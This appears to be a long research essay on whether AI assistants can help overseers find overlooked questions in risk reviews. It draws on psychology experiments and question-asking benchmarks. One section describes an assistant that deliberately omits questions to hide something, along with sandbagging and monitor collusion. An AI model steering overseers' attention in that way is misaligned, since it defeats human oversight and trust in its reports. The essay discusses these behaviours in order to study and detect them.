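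Christiano's argument about software bears more directly on unasked questions. He said it is extremely hard to establish that a program has no security flaw, because an attacker needs only one weak spot and the defender has to check everything. But when someone correctly points out a particular flaw, others can usually confirm it easily by carrying out the attack. Wentworth answered that people would seldom notice the exceptions, in which somebody points out a real flaw and others cannot confirm it. He cited juries, which often cannot tell when one lawyer has exposed a real error in the other's case, and suggested looking for software examples in a contest for deliberately confusing code. Christiano had already looked at some results from a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, and replied that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly easily once someone pointed them out.

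The circularity argument fails when a question is easy to answer and the overseer has even a very rough sense of the danger. A good question points to a flaw, and the overseer does not have to know beforehand that the question is important. As in the two-flaw example, a rough sense of the danger is enough to justify an easy check. Nobody needs special expertise to see why it makes sense to ask whether the contractors' platforms run the usual filters, and an engineer could have found out by looking.

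Overseers also bring their own values to the judgement, which the assistant cannot replace. *Human AI complementarity a goal for amplified oversight* argues that people are by definition the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to draw out of them. The lord knows no chemistry, but nobody has to tell him that an explosion under his walls would matter. An assistant can tell him that the explosion is possible and leave him to judge its importance.

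The argument is much stronger when the overseer lacks the expertise to judge whether a question matters and the answer is slow, expensive or dangerous to obtain. Leaded petrol, another of Wentworth's examples, made engines run more smoothly, and its harms became visible only after decades of widespread use. An official who knew no toxicology could not have told a sound question about lead from idle worries about a new fuel, and no quick laboratory test would have answered that question. Officials can consult toxicologists, but overseers lose that option when the AI system understands the subject better than every available expert.

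Even if answers can be checked perfectly, someone still has to choose the question. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) discusses mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a person no longer has to check hundreds of pages of argument and only needs to confirm that one short formal statement means what mathematicians intend by the theorem. The person must still decide whether that statement poses the right question. If engineers use the same method to prove that a program meets its specification, the proof does not protect against a requirement they forgot to specify.

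An overseer may therefore be able to confirm that each of an assistant's questions is worth asking but have no way to confirm that the list is complete. Wentworth's argument shows that such a list does not prove that a review has missed nothing, but it does not show that the list is useless.

### Many models, or specialised ones

Another researcher suggested to Wentworth that overseers could use many models, including small ones, trained and prompted in different ways to look for harmful side effects. Collusion would be harder if the models could communicate only in readable text. Wentworth replied that asking an AI which questions to ask is in effect asking it what to do, so it is safe only if the developers have already solved the alignment problem for that system. He saw no reliable way to train for good answers, because human raters make systematic mistakes. Training a model to imitate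 people avoids that problem, but he expected it to help mostly with problems that people were already close to solving.

But an overseer who follows the advice of five models needs that advice to be right, while collecting their questions only requires one model to raise the missing question. Suppose each model has a 30% chance of missing a particular question. If their misses are independent, all five will miss it about 0.2% of the time. If they all miss it for the same reason, the figure stays at 30%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make the outputs of AI systems more alike than those of people. Researchers can measure how often models miss the same questions.

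Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the AI research organisation Transluce, wants to train assistants specially for oversight. He argues that ordinary chatbots won't be superhuman overseers until AI is superhuman in general, which is too late. He is optimistic about specialised training because some problems are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as a situation in which a coding assistant inserts malware into a user's program. Developers can therefore score an oversight assistant's attempts automatically and train it on enormous amounts of data. Transluce trained a small model to describe what makes individual units inside a language model respond, and scored each description by how well it predicted the unit's activity. The small model outperformed GPT-4, which is probably about ten times larger.

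This is good evidence that skill at one oversight task can exceed general ability, but answers in that task could be checked against the units' recorded activity, and there is no such answer key for a list of unasked questions. The questions that Steinhardt (2026) would like to ask such assistants also come from people. One, from *Oversight Foundation Models*, is "What are important situations where the model sandbags?", meaning situations where it deliberately performs below its ability. Someone had to think of sandbagging, but the question is broad enough that the answer could be a situation nobody had in mind. Automated auditing tools apply the same idea.

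Steinhardt proposes to judge an assistant by whether its users can answer probing questions about the system they oversee, and whether that system surprises them less. The probing questions are limited by the ability of the person who writes them. Surprises are a better measure here because they can come from things nobody thought to test, although in a dangerous system they may come too late.

### An assistant with its own motives

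If an assistant misses a question only because its ability is limited, its good questions still help, and another model or a second attempt may supply the missing one. An assistant that is hiding something poses a different problem because it can omit questions deliberately. Suppose it gives the overseer 30 excellent questions, none of them about the subject it is hiding, and the overseer has time for ten. All ten could pass the three-part test. The assistant would have said nothing false, and the overseer would feel well served.

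Inspecting those ten questions would not reveal the steering, because the evidence is in what the list leaves out. Testers can plant a flaw, especially one in the assistant itself or a copy of it, and see whether the assistant asks about it, but a capable assistant might recognise the test. They can also compare its list with lists from other developers' models, which is useful only if those models do not share the motive. Wentworth fears that acting even once on malicious advice could destroy people's ability to correct later mistakes. Questions are safer than instructions in this respect because pursuing one usually means looking at something, though looking can also do harm, as the lord's gunpowder test shows.

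Training can steer attention in the same way even if the assistant has no motive to do so. Wentworth compares it to a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages and gets programs that fail silently. If developers reward an assistant whenever people find its questions insightful, it may learn to ask impressive questions and drop the dull one about a logging setting. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* similarly argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

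In the discussion of Wentworth's post, William Saunders suggested that developers could reward an AI for criticism that makes people unhappy with a proposed action. He recognised that the AI might also learn to turn people against good actions, and thought debate or another check would be needed. He considered the problem hard but not hopeless. Developers could avoid part of it by rewarding questions for what their answers reveal, at least where somebody can find those answers. When a reader asked Steinhardt about scheming, he replied that oversight models can be much smaller than the systems they examine and so are less likely to develop strange properties. Small size makes a hidden motive less likely, but it doesn't prevent training from favouring questions that please the raters.

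### Which parts of the dispute evidence can settle

Wentworth thinks his argument applies to AI that is only slightly more capable than people, and even to the gap between more and less able people. That makes much of it testable now. Researchers can compare the questions that non-specialists write with those that specialists consider decisive, to see how much the non-specialists miss. They can then mix the specialists' questions with plausible but unimportant ones and ask the non-specialists to pick out the decisive ones. If the non-specialists do no better than chance, that would strongly support the circularity argument. If they choose well, overseers can benefit from questions they could not have produced.

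Experiments can also test Shlegeris's side of the argument. Developers can train a model to have a known flaw, confirm by other means that it has the relevant knowledge, and ask it broad questions to see whether its answers reveal the flaw. Whether assistants raise such matters unprompted, and whether busy overseers pursue them, are also empirical questions.

Research on oversight in general suggests that the answer will vary by task. A study summarised by IAIFI, a physics and AI institute, used games to measure how well oversight works across gaps in ability. Debate looked workable, but code auditing and social deduction, in which players try to identify hidden opponents, were much harder to make safe. Some success rates were only about 10%, though the figures depend on the models and games chosen. Winning such a game differs from raising a question that someone else missed, but the variation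 between games is evidence against any general rule that checking is easy or hopeless.

Experiments with small gaps in ability cannot show what happens when the gap is very large, or how an assistant with a hidden motive behaves when it knows nobody is testing it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later response to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and improve it step by step until it fully accepts correction. Its author thinks this way of building a superintelligence would probably fail.

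## Experiments on what people leave out when they set their own questions

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much people leave out when they set their own questions. Their experiments give a rough idea of how much an AI assistant could add. Some also tested simple remedies, such as a printed list or a brief warning, and an assistant is worth using only if it does better than these.

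### A fault tree with missing branches

Engineers use a fault tree to work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 on whether people notice when such a tree is incomplete. College students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". The researchers warned the students that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

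Some students saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. If they had allowed for what was missing, they would have moved the failures from those branches to "all other problems". The experimenters later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The last column of the table shows how many failures each group should have put under "all other problems", based on the estimates of people who saw the full tree.

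| Group | Branches removed | Failures per 100 put under "other" | Expected under "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8 | – |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0 | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5 | 44.1 |

The students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches moved only about 16% of the missing failures to "other". They spread the rest over the branches they could see. A second study repeated the result. More worryingly, it also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

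Slovic and colleagues judged that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students were. Their figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that, moving about 41% of the missing failures to "other", although the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not adjust fully.

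Part of the effect may come from how people sort causes. A student who sees no branch for the starting system might reasonably put a dead starter motor under "battery", even if they remember that starter motors fail. Such sorting would not explain why the shortened tree made failure as a whole seem less likely.

An overseer who reads a developer's list of dangers is in much the same position as these students. The overseer can set aside some probability for unlisted flaws, as in the two-flaw example, but the experiment suggests that most people will set aside too little, even when the list includes a line for everything else. The experiment leaves open whether the students could have named the missing branches if asked to write their own list.

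### Objectives that people recognise but do not list

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to write their own lists of objectives, the things they wanted from a decision. A person's objectives largely determine which questions they ask. For example, a student choosing a business school who forgets that location matters will not ask where each school is.

All three experiments followed the same steps. Participants tried to list every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. They then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives and ticked those relevant to them. Finally, they matched the ticked items to their own lists. Any ticked item without a match was an objective the person considered relevant but had not thought to write down.

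| | Choosing a business school | Choosing a business school, with importance ranked a week later | Choosing a summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Relevant objectives ticked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the person's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only from the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In each experiment, people missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later accepted. The first two groups had already chosen a business school in real life. The students in the internship group were still making their choice. They had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people, but they did no better.

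Participants left out objectives that mattered to them. In the second experiment, 35% had not listed the objective they later ranked as most important, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. On a scale from 1 to 9, the internship students gave an average importance rating of 7.4 to the objectives they had listed themselves and 6.8 to those they had only recognised.

Ticking a box takes little effort, so some participants may have ticked items to seem thorough. To check for careless rating, the researchers added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings. It averaged only 2.9, so the students were not rating everything highly. Some items on the master list also overlap. "Enhances my resume" and "Improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers" are nearly the same objective, and splitting an idea in two can make a person's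 own list look less complete. But participants could match one of their own entries to several items, which made their lists look more complete, and they matched generously. One student matched an enjoyable environment to making good networking contacts. The researchers therefore think their figures understate the gap.

On the three-part test, these experiments give unusually good evidence that items were absent from people's own lists, because participants wrote those lists before seeing the other one. The evidence on relevance is weaker. An objective can matter a great deal without changing the choice, for instance if every internship on offer meets it equally well. The experiments give no evidence on uptake, and Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that the omissions made anyone's decision worse.

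The participants readily recognised objectives they had failed to produce, which is some evidence against Wentworth's claim that people who cannot produce a good question cannot recognise one either. But each participant was the best judge of what they wanted, whereas recognising a technical danger may take knowledge that an overseer lacks.

### Twelve executives at Seagate

A business case reported with the experiments is closer to a risk review than the experiments are. In 1995 Keeney began helping Seagate Technology, then the world's largest maker of disc drives, to set objectives for a software company it was assembling from about a dozen acquired firms. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, first letting them talk freely and then asking about groups they had barely mentioned, such as customers, shareholders and society. Each executive later received a written list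 of their objectives and could add to it.

The combined list contained 39 specific objectives. Individually, the executives had mentioned between 8 and 23 of them, and about 14 (36%) on average. When Keeney presented the combined list, the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted to achieve. Agreeing in a meeting is a looser standard than ticking items in private, and some executives may have gone along with objectives they cared little about. Still, the executives were well informed, had strong reasons to be thorough, and had help that most reviewers never get.

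Pooling the lists helped more than anything Keeney did with one executive at a time, but the result depended on which executives took part. Three of the 39 objectives, including being a good corporate citizen, came from a single executive each. If the executive who named that one had missed the interview, the combined list would have lacked it but looked just as complete.

Pooling also works less well when people overlook the same things, and there is evidence that they often do. Slovic and colleagues report that people judged accidents to cause as many deaths as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States had similar slants, with more than three times as many articles about accidents as about disease. The researchers could not tell whether the newspapers shaped their readers' beliefs or reflected them. Either way, a second reviewer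 who has read the same news is likely to overlook the same less dramatic dangers.

Experts also overlook routes to disaster. The same authors list several ways this happens, and many of their examples involve connections between parts that people understood well separately. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the electrical cables for several safety systems ran close together, and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. These are the missing links of Karni and Vierø's theory. The authors picked the examples after the accidents, so the examples illustrate what experts miss but not how often they miss it.

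### How much a person must know to ask

At a seminar on computing techniques intended for beginners, the beginners said little and experienced programmers dominated the discussion. Afterwards, Naomi Miyake and Donald Norman doubted that the people who know least ask the most questions, as they would if unasked questions came simply from gaps in knowledge. They tested the idea in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known* (1978) on 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors.

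Half of the students first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands in a simple text editor. All the students then studied a different editor, either from an easy manual full of concrete examples or from a technical one written for experienced readers. This made four groups of 15. The students read the manual one card at a time and said aloud any question that came to mind. The experimenter never answered the questions, so that every student had the same information.

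With the easy manual, untrained students' questions covered an average of 15.1 different concepts, and trained students' questions covered 5.9. With the hard manual, trained students covered more concepts than untrained students, 15.3 compared with 12.5. The difference in the effect of training between the two manuals was much too large to attribute to chance.

The title makes a narrower claim, that people can know too little to ask, and the evidence for that is weaker. The evidence is the gap between 12.5 and 15.3, which is small compared with the differences between students within each group. The gap became statistically significant only after Miyake and Norman adjusted for how talkative each student had been in an earlier task, learning the rules of an African board game. The adjustment was sensible, but the untrained students still raised about a dozen concepts each, even with a manual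 far above their level.

Nobody assessed whether those were the right questions. An overseer who asks a dozen things about unfamiliar vocabulary may never ask the one question that the decision depends on. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well a review is going. The trained students with the easy manual asked few because they already understood it, while the beginners at the seminar probably asked few because they were lost. An assistant could help the beginners just by explaining the material at their level, and they might then ask better questions of their own.

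### Art students and the problems they set themselves

Psychologists who study creativity have treated choosing a problem as a separate skill, which they call problem finding. In the best-known study, described in *The Creative Vision* (1976), Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave 31 art students in Chicago a table with 27 objects and asked each student to choose some, arrange them on another table and draw the result. The students had to decide for themselves what the drawing would be about.

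The researchers recorded how many objects each student handled, how unusual the chosen objects were and how long the student kept changing the composition. Students who explored more before and during the drawing tended to make drawings that judges rated as more original. When the researchers followed up about seven years later, these students also tended to have done better as artists.

The group was too small to provide strong evidence for that prediction. With 31 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Later research has mostly supported a weaker version of the idea. A 2020 meta-analysis by Abdulla and colleagues found that people who do well on measures of problem finding also tend to do well on measures of creativity, but the relationship is modest.

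The study is of limited use for judging oversight. Handling many objects is a sign of exploration, but there was no list of drawings a student should have considered, so nobody could say what a student had missed. Originality is also a poor standard for a risk review, where the most valuable question may be as dull as whether a filter is on. Exploring before settling on a problem is still a plausible habit for reviewers to copy. They could spend time with a system's logs, contractors and test environments before deciding what the review is about.

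### Imagining that the plan has failed

The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, is a popular technique for finding overlooked dangers. Before a project begins, its leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, and the team then reviews them. Treating the failure as a given makes it easier for people to voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal.

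Supporters of the premortem often claim that it makes people 30% better at identifying what will go wrong. In *The premortem*, Collins traces this figure to a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. In their study, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, but Klein's article cited the paper as showing that people became better at identifying reasons "correctly".

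The difference matters because the extra items on a longer list may all be irrelevant. Even if they were all relevant, a 30% increase would not close the gap that Bond and colleagues measured. The internship students listed about 7 of the 15 objectives they later accepted, and 30% more would have brought them to only about 9.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem more directly in 2010 by asking people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses. Lower confidence is useful when people are overconfident, as they usually are about plans. But like a reserve for unknown flaws, it doesn't help a reviewer find the flaws.

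*Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports that premortems reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort. A developer who runs a premortem on its own safety work could similarly list many reasons involving hostile outsiders and few involving its own miscommunication. The bias is probably weaker when outside reviewers run the premortem, because they have less reason to protect the developer's reputation.

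### Category names and warnings

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, identified two causes of the gap they had found two years earlier. People do not think broadly enough about the kinds of objective that might matter, and they do not think deeply enough about each kind.

Three experiments tested ways to help people list more objectives. Giving people category names led them to list more, as did challenging them to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing. Neither method lowered the quality of the lists. Other methods, such as showing people sample objectives or challenging them without a warning, helped less.

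This result is better than the premortem's, because Bond and colleagues checked quality as well as quantity. A chatbot that offers a few example questions is using one of the weaker remedies. The result suggests it could help more by telling the overseer, "You have listed nothing about contractors, and your list is probably missing something important", and then leaving the overseer to think. Overseers know things about their own organisations that no assistant has read, and a category name gives them a reason to search that knowledge.

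Category prompts have limits too. A skilled interviewer gave the Seagate executives such prompts, and they still mentioned only about a third of the combined list. The prompts also depend on someone choosing useful categories. A reviewer of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report might have thought of the feedback platforms if a prompt had named "people outside the company who use unreleased models", but probably not if it had named only "model behaviour".

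### The baseline for an AI assistant

The master lists in the 2008 experiments were ordinary checklists. The researchers wrote the first one by brainstorming and talking to former students, and it fitted on a page. On average, it included 7.6 relevant objectives that a participant had not written down. An AI assistant that did the same would have looked very impressive compared with unaided people, even though it would have added nothing beyond what a printed checklist provides.

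An assistant should therefore have to outperform a person who has good ordinary help. At a minimum, that person should have as much time as the assisted group, a set of category names and a warning that the list is incomplete. They should also have a checklist if one exists. The assistant should get credit only for decision-relevant questions that are on neither the person's own list nor the checklist. Suppose a reviewer lists 6 good questions, a checklist adds 7 and an assistant adds 8, 6 of which are also on the checklist. The assistant gets credit for 2 questions.

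Those 2 could still be valuable, because people who write checklists also miss things. Bond and colleagues left the school's ranking off their first list of reasons for choosing a business school, then added it for the next experiment after several participants wrote it in. They could correct the list because thousands of students face the same choice every year. The first review of a new kind of AI system has no earlier participants to point out what is missing, so the baseline is weaker and an assistant has more room to help.

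In a trial, reviewers should write their own questions first, as the three-part test requires. The fault-tree experiment suggests that once they see another list, they may mistake it for a complete one. An assistant's list could have this effect as easily as a printed one, perhaps more easily if it is long and well organised. Reviewers should therefore also estimate, before and after they see the list, how likely it is that something important is still missing. If their estimate falls much more than the new questions justify, the assistant may have made them less careful while also making the review longer.

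## Benchmarks of whether models notice gaps and ask about them

Trials with human reviewers are slow and expensive. A cheaper first step is to use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, which can measure whether a model working alone notices that information is missing and asks for it. Some benchmarks score the model's questions against an answer key, while others rely on people or other models to judge them. Most of the models in the published studies date from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved quickly since then, so a low score is weak evidence about the assistant an overseer would use today.

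### One missing fact

In the simplest kind of test, the model receives a problem that lacks one fact and must choose the question that would supply it. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must work out how many she has now. The model can ask how many eggs she started with, ask how many she ate, or answer that it doesn't need to ask anything. Only the first choice is right, because the problem already gives the number she ate.

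*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) contains thousands of these problems, made by removing an essential fact from complete ones. Some are school maths problems, written in words or as equations. Others are logic puzzles about the character of an imaginary person called Alice. In the planning problems, the model has to find the shortest way to rearrange some blocks but isn't told exactly how they are stacked at the start. The table shows how often each model chose a correct question when it was given no worked examples and wasn't told to reason step by step.

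| | Maths in words | Maths in equations | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 91% | 98% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 85% | 97% | 37% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 91% | 95% | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 87% | 97% | 27% | 24% |
| Simple search program, ten steps deep | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 94% |

Random guessing would take about 6 tries on average to find a correct question in the logic puzzles and more than 18 in the planning problems, so the best models did far better than chance, and the search program did better still. Finding the right question in these problems requires no insight, because the list contains every possible question and a computer can check each one.

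Li and colleagues also tested whether models choose the wrong questions because they can't solve the underlying problem. They restored the missing fact, kept only the problems that a model could then solve, and scored its choice of question on those. Planning scores mostly rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, but logic scores hardly changed. The check was weak for the logic puzzles. Their answers are either true or false, and a model had to get only one version of each puzzle right, so nearly every puzzle passed the filter.

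A question counts as correct in this test only if its answer settles the whole problem. In real use, an answer often settles only part of a decision, and an overseer would rank questions by their value of information.

### Several missing facts

A follow-up by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (August 2026), tested models on problems that lack up to four facts. The models asked one question at a time and decided when to stop. In one example, an animal that can swim might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. To be sure which it is, a player needs to find out whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. The tests covered maths, logic, gene regulation, medical diagnosis and the game of 20 questions. The models included GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025).

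By then, models reliably solved the equation problems even with several facts missing, so the researchers had to write a harder set. The logic puzzles were still difficult. Models mistook an incomplete puzzle for a complete one in only about 0.6% of cases, but they were poor at judging how much was missing. When a puzzle lacked two facts, they underestimated the number of missing facts more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

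The models had even more trouble identifying the missing facts. No model picked the right pair in more than 40% of the puzzles that lacked two facts, or the right three in more than 20% of those that lacked three. Telling them how many facts to look for helped only a little. The models did solve the puzzles once they had the missing facts. This suggests that solving a problem and finding the right question are separate skills, and it is stronger evidence than the earlier check.

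The researchers also examined the reasoning that models wrote before their first question. If it mentioned the facts that mattered, the model was more likely to end up with enough information, even when its first question was about something else. Remarking that information was missing made almost no difference. Similarly, a reviewer who allows for unknown flaws still doesn't know where to look for them.

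A poor first question did little harm if the second was good. For 12 of 14 models, the chance of eventually getting enough information was then within 5 percentage points of the chance after a good first question. Models also often did better when they spread the same number of questions over several rounds, because each answer could guide the next question. If this holds outside puzzles, an overseer should let an assistant ask, see the answer and ask again, instead of requesting all its questions at once.

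In most of these tests, the model chose from a list of possible questions. In the game 20 questions, it had to write its own, although the hidden object still came from a fixed set, such as animals or foods. Models' early questions ruled out most of the candidates, but their later ones often failed to separate the few similar candidates that remained. Even this game doesn't include a possibility that the player is entirely unaware of, like flaw B in the two-flaw example.

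### Lines missing from a document

Reviewers often need to notice what a document leaves out. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the easiest version of this task by giving models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. The score, out of 100, fell when a model overlooked a missing line or listed a line that was still there.

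The best overall scores were 71 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both models from the first half of 2025 run with extra reasoning. No model scored above 40 on the software changes. Models found added lines far more easily than missing ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on software changes.

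Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, a mechanism in the transformer design that nearly all language models use. As a model processes each piece of text, attention lets it draw on whichever other pieces seem most relevant. Attention can pick out an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing in the copy to pick out, so the model has to look for each line of the original in the copy and detect that one has no match.

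To test this explanation, the researchers put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without extra reasoning rose from 67 to 83, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40 to 62. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would help a human reader too.

Models tended to do worse on poems and number sequences when the researchers removed a smaller share of the lines. This is worrying for reviews, because a risk report that covers nearly everything but omits one important system is more like this harder case.

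A model that can run software could immediately find lines missing from a copy by using an ordinary file-comparison program. Reviews are harder because no complete original exists. Nobody had a full version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with a section on the contractors' platforms, to compare with the published one.

### Facts missing from a clinical note

AI scribes in medicine fall between these two cases. Many doctors now use these programs to listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. A reviewer can compare the draft with a transcript of what people said, but there is no perfect note to compare it with. Developers commonly check the notes with an "AI judge", a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems.

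Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how well LLM judges find omissions. They prepared 293 notes that each lacked one fact from the consultation and 202 that each contained an added or altered fact. Every flawed note had a twin without the flaw. They tested eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model with extra reasoning turned off. Depending on the version, the judge rated the flawed note below its twin in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, and in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing at random would give 50%.

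In practice, a judge sees a single note, without another version to compare it with. Among the versions of the judge that gave numerical scores, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the sound ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Telling the judge to look for missing information, repeating the question eight times and searching automatically for better instructions did not make the judge usable.

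Changing the task did help. In the researchers' method, a model first lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes doubtful facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining one. The model then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if a critical fact is missing. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. Each flag names the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, so a doctor knows what to check.

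The automatic search had found instructions for doing the same procedure in a single step, but they worked only after the researchers let the model reason at length. The model then caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. This version costs about a tenth as much for a single note, but it returns only a score, not what is missing.

Extra reasoning and the list of facts each helped less on their own than separate verdicts on each fact. On one subset of notes, an ordinary judge rated the note with the omission below the same note without it in 57% of pairs. Giving the judge the list of facts raised this to 63%, giving it time to reason raised it to 67%, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%. This is also evidence against treating attention as a fixed barrier, since the same model found many more omissions when it had something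 definite to look for.

One objection is that the test favors the researchers' method, because they built both by listing facts from transcripts. They answer that a much cruder method, with different instructions and a list written by a different model, did about as well at telling the notes in a pair apart. A doctor, who was also one of the paper's authors, reviewed ten of the 35 notes on which their method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with their method every time without knowing which had said what. However, neither method could reliably spot a fact missing from its proper place in the note if the note mentioned it elsewhere. The researchers also had to reset the thresholds that had worked in the test when they used real notes from commercial scribes.

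The remedy, a list of specific questions, resembles the category names that helped people list more of their objectives. "Is anything missing?" gives a model or a person little guidance, while "Does the note record the allergy?" is easy to check. In a clinic, the list can come from the transcript, but a risk review needs another source. An assistant with access to a company's records could list every system through which people can reach a model, then check whether the risk report covers each one. That might have exposed the gap over the contractors' platforms, but it would not reveal a danger that appears nowhere in the records.

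### Noticing without asking

A model may also detect a gap and not mention it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, studied this with 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the same models were just given the questions, they nearly always answered. Even the models that most often asked what the user meant did so in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

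The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called everything ambiguous would identify every ambiguous question without understanding any of them. The researchers had also told the models to answer, so it isn't surprising that they did. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 (April 2025), were old for a paper of May 2026. Su and Cardie suggest that training is the cause, because people who rate replies tend to reward answers over requests for clarification. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

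A narrow instruction can also keep a model from mentioning something more serious than an ambiguity. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), models given a specific task left out critical findings that they could report when the instructions were open-ended. In the radiology cases, the task was to recommend a work-up for a nodule, a small lump, and in 91% of cases the models did so but omitted a critical finding. A separate control tested whether the open-ended instruction merely led models to report findings that weren't there. Anthropic's models did so in at most 18% of trials and GPT-4o in 36%, so some of GPT-4o's apparent detections were guesses, but all the models could distinguish to some extent between cases with and without a finding.

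An overseer can address this kind of silence by asking, after an assistant finishes a specific task, what else in the material deserves attention. This is a modest version of the broad questions that Shlegeris recommended. It helps only with what the model has noticed, and it will produce some false alarms.

### Questions that challenge an argument

Tests with an answer key work only where somebody knows what is missing. To test questions about ordinary arguments, researchers have used the work of the philosopher Douglas Walton, who described common patterns of argument, called argumentation schemes, and the critical questions that go with each. A critical question exposes an assumption that an argument depends on. Suppose someone says you don't need sunscreen today because they went without it yesterday and were fine. This is an argument from analogy, and its critical questions include whether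 today's weather will be like yesterday's and whether your skin is like theirs. If their reason is instead that Dr. Smith said so, it is an argument from expert opinion, and the critical questions include whether Dr. Smith is an expert in skin care and whether other experts agree.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected 220 passages of real argument from sources such as US election debates and an online discussion of airline policy. They produced nearly 5,000 questions about the passages, partly from Walton's templates and partly with the language model Llama 3. Journalists and fact-checkers then labelled each question as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if it was reasonable but its answer was unlikely to do so, or invalid if its answer could not. About 61% of the questions were useful. In the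 final practice round, two annotators agreed moderately well, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

To score a new model, the researchers have it write three questions about each of 34 passages. For each question, a program looks for a labelled question that requests the same information and copies its label. The model's score is the percentage of its questions that count as useful. When scores were averaged over three ways of matching questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) came first among 11 models with 57%, and o4-mini (April 2025) and GPT-4o (August 2024) scored 54%.

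The researchers needed the labelled questions because the models they tried as judges performed poorly without them. When models labelled questions directly from the written guidelines, their agreement with people never rose above 0.1, barely better than chance. This slightly supports Wentworth's worry about recognising good questions, though here the models were the poor judges. The researchers tried only models from 2024 in this role.

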